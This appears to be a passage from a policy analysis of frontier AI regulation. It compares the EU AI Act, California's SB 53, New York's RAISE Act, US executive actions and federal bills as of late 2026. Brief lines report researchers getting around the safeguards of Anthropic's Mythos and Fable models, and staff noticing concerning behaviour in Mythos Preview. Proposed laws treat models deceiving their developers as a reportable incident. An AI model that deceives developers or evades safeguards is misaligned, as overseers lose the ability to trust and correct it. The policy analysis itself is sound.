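| Report to the government | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted by executive order in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted | Adopted in California | Omitted |
| Fine those who break the rules | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Omitted |
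| License release or training | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

### Standards and risk assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly foundation models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if they are just as capable. Compute is therefore a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one "Frontier AI Regulation" used as an example.

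The developer of such a model must test it, including with red-team attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They largely cover two of the paper's four standards, risk assessment and monitoring after release. The Act has nothing like the paper's four risk levels, so it doesn't specify which test result should stop a release.

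The Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 supplies some of that detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, checks each new model against that level and, before release, sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These closely match the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities, including disinformation, which Biden's executive order had left out. Anderljung also helped to write the code. But by 2025 most people in the field worried about these dangers, and the leading companies were already testing for several of them, so the drafters could easily have arrived at this list without the paper.

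Signing is optional, because a developer can show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites American companies' signatures as evidence that these companies already coordinate internationally. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to its models.

The code is weaker than the paper on outside scrutiny. Signatories should bring in independent evaluators, but they can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while the profession is so small, but it means that a shortage of evaluators relaxes the rule. "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that governments end the shortage by helping to build a profession of AI auditors.

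A year before the code, 16 companies made similar promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that point. This goes as far as what the paper proposes for its highest risk level, and further than any American law. But each company chose its own limit, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored it, because the commitments had no legal force. A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew its promise to pause, described earlier.

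California made such promises partly enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act later in 2025 and has since amended it to follow California's text closely. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law of mid-2026 builds on both, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

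AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues had given much the same reason for starting with principles. But each company decides how demanding its framework will be, so the law is useful against companies that break their commitments but not against those that commit to little. Under SB 53 a developer may even change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic could therefore have openly dropped its promise to pause without breaking the law.

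These laws also address smaller harms than Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Shevlane and colleagues set their threshold for extreme harm several hundred times higher. A lower threshold covers more plausible accidents, and a company can more easily assess the chance of a disaster that has some precedent.

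### What regulators can now see

Biden's executive order created the first compulsory reporting system for frontier models, which lasted just over a year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter, but had not finalized it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Since then the federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Companies can refuse, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains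 hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not published it. The government may therefore know a good deal about the companies' models, but outsiders can't judge how good the tests are.

The states adopted more of what the paper had called regulatory visibility. SB 53 uses three of the four sources of information that the paper listed, leaving out audits. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. Any developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, which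 go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

In its case for a development licence, "Frontier AI Regulation" warned that a model can do harm before its release. SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials might learn from these summaries of trouble like the behaviour that Anthropic's staff noticed in Mythos Preview before its limited release, but they couldn't do much about it because the law provides no power to halt internal use.

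Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 favors transparency and disclosure over control, in the belief that future AI policy will need the information. "Frontier AI Regulation" also recommended disclosure before control. This approach works only if someone reads the reports and can act on them. The clinical trials database that Guha and colleagues described shows the risk, since officials did not enforce its rules.

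Registration, which the paper mentioned in its abstract but did not develop, has become law in the EU. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Because developers plan their compute in advance, they usually have to do this before training ends, but they don't have to wait for a reply before they continue. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk.

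The White House has also started to press AI companies to accept outside scrutiny. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for standards on controlling their models and for reviews by their boards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the underlying accord nonbinding. The companies have four weeks to find auditors, which is very little time, but the deadline covers only hiring, so the audits themselves could take longer. "Frontier AI Regulation" warned that a rushed audit can do harm by giving false assurance.

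### Fines and the power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent to the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues described. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A large investigation would normally take longer than the four months that had passed by early December, so it is too soon to judge the AI Office by its cases.

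The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is large enough to matter to a large company. In the earlier example, a company gained $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing its tests, and the fine had to exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The EU's maximum reaches that sum for a company with revenue of about $67 billion. A developer with revenue of $5 billion would face at most $150 million, far too little to deter it in this example. The threat of losing the European market is probably more persuasive to such a company.

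An order to withdraw a model can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so it works much better against a company that sells only online access.

American state penalties are far smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a thousandth of what the company in the same example stands to gain. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company might still obey to protect its reputation or avoid a public court case, and most of these duties cost a large developer so little that it has no strong reason to refuse. The fines would matter more if the law required something expensive, such as delaying a release.

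New York's frontier AI law was not yet in effect in 2026, and California's had been in effect for less than a year. The federal government, which had no frontier AI law, took the most drastic action against a frontier model that year.

### Stopping a release without a licensing law

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, and calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, says that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". His office emphasises the models' hacking ability but also mentions insufficient guardrails as a danger. The two accounts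 are consistent, because weak safeguards matter most on a model that can do serious damage.

By August this no longer looked like an isolated case. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, so it has a reason to make the existing arrangements look arbitrary. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the practice in similar terms in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise it.

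This seems inconsistent with the June order, which according to Mills explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. No American law requires a frontier developer to get permission to train a model or release it to the public, but a developer that expects the government to stop it will ask first anyway.

The arrangement shows that the government can, at least sometimes, do something if it learns that a company is about to release a dangerous model. Anderljung and Korinek had left that question open in January 2024. The Institute for Law & AI had identified export controls as one of the existing powers that might help. But export law is poorly suited to this purpose, since it governs transfers to foreigners and doesn't address what a model might do at home.

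It also reverses the order that the paper recommended, which was for governments to have enforceable standards, reliable tests and expert staff before using their strongest powers. Officials have used a strong power while the testing framework remains unpublished. Companies therefore don't know what they have to prove, their rivals can't check whether officials treat everyone alike, and the public can't judge whether officials had a good reason to hold a model back. Someone who worries about severe risks might still prefer this to governments having no such power, especially after the advances in cyberattack described earlier. But secret criteria make regulatory capture harder to detect than a published licensing scheme would.

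### What California gave up

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, shows which proposals met the most resistance. The state's legislature passed it in August 2024, but it did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risks, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have helped with oversight.

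Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them, and might therefore give the public a false sense of security. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, summarises the objection in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) as a concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentions another complaint, that a fixed compute threshold might become obsolete.

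A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold drew much of the public criticism of SB 1047 in 2024, but it evidently wasn't what made the bill unacceptable to Newsom.

| Element of SB 1047 | In SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Kept, with a revenue test for the heavier duties instead of the $100 million training cost |
| Written safety plan | Kept, and large developers must publish it |
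| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Kept |
| Legal duty to take reasonable care | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped |
| Identity checks on buyers of large amounts of compute | Dropped |
| New oversight board | Dropped |

No provisions that would have let an outsider challenge a developer's decision to release a model survived, but nearly all those that produced information did. The Carnegie Endowment sees the same shift from liability towards transparency in other states. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

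Political circumstances also changed between the two Californian bills, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the text. The expert report that Newsom had commissioned made thresholds and disclosure easier for him to defend, and Trump's revocation of Biden's order left the states with more to do. Companies had also promised at Seoul to write safety frameworks, so a law requiring them added little to what they had already agreed to do. Even so, the pattern matches what Schuett and colleagues found among experts in 2023. Almost everyone supported testing, and support was weaker for practices that gave the government some control.

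Some of the lost measures have since been proposed again. The bill that Lieu introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported this, though pollsters asking such questions rarely mention what a requirement would cost. All three main bills before Congress in December 2026 include outside evaluation and a power to block a model.

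### The bills before Congress

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, turned to compulsory testing in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department programme for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Eleven AI bills had passed through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

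Three more ambitious proposals were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
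| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff placed inside companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Closest counterpart in the 2023 paper | Reporting, audits and a supervisory authority | Deployment licence | Compulsory standards, with some control over development |

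The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of any of them, describing the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored that version, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, so some details in the summary may be dropped.

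The July bill sorted developers into three tiers. Anyone who trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to let a licensed verification organisation assess its models continuously. The scheme combines the compute threshold in the paper's appendix with the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025.

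The bill also closes the loophole for open-weight models described in the appendix, by counting the original training run together with any later substantial modification. In the earlier example, the company that downloads a model and trains it past 10^26 FLOP would be covered, though the original developer still would not.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improved. The July bill instead let the regulator raise its thresholds by rule, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would spare more developers as computing gets cheaper, but without a power to lower them, the regulator could not cover a dangerous model made with less than 10^26 operations, even if it understood the danger.

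The July bill grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft's list of critical safety incidents left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws included. The July bill added deception to the list and, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. That essay welcomes the bill's public registry as the first federal list of frontier developers. The registry would also show the Commerce Department who owns them.

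The July bill relied on emergency orders instead of a licence. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

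The main difference from a licence is that an emergency order puts the burden of proof on the Secretary instead of the developer. If a test result is uncertain, a licensing system keeps the model off the market until the developer resolves the uncertainty, whereas under emergency powers the model stays on sale because the Secretary can't show that a catastrophe is imminent. Mark and Scher's analysis suggests that emergency orders are easier to defend in court. They suit models whose danger becomes obvious in use, but work poorly for open-weight models because an order issued after publication comes too late.

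The bill would also have made these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would presumably have stopped the administration from using export law for this purpose and replaced unpublished criteria with written findings that a judge could review.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. In the opening of his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff describes the bill as common-sense regulation of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The bill's approval requirement corresponds to the deployment licence discussed in the paper, but "Frontier AI Regulation" recommended only that governments prepare to require such licences.

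The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development, with government evaluators testing models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or how much the company put into developing them, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. "Frontier AI Regulation" had only advised developers to avoid large jumps in capability.

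The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If recent trends continued, the best open-weight models would by then have overtaken the closed models that existed when the law passed.

### Who gets to regulate

For most of 2026, federal politicians were trying to replace state AI laws as well as write their own. In June, Roll Call reported on a draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July FRONTIER Act was narrower, but its summary included no time limit. It barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, and named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.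 A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

None of the three early December proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican among its sponsors, also wanted to let states such as Utah write their own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues considered this a remarkable change in what was politically acceptable.

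Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. KPMG warns that some of the frontier AI laws may face such a challenge. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

Until one of those things happens, state laws may in effect set national rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. That is likely for the duties now in force, since a company can publish the same safety framework everywhere. It would be less certain if a state tried to delay a release, because a company might withhold the model from that state alone.

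The bills introduced in 2026 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects of all three main proposals. The president, whose June order rejected mandatory licensing, will still need to sign them.
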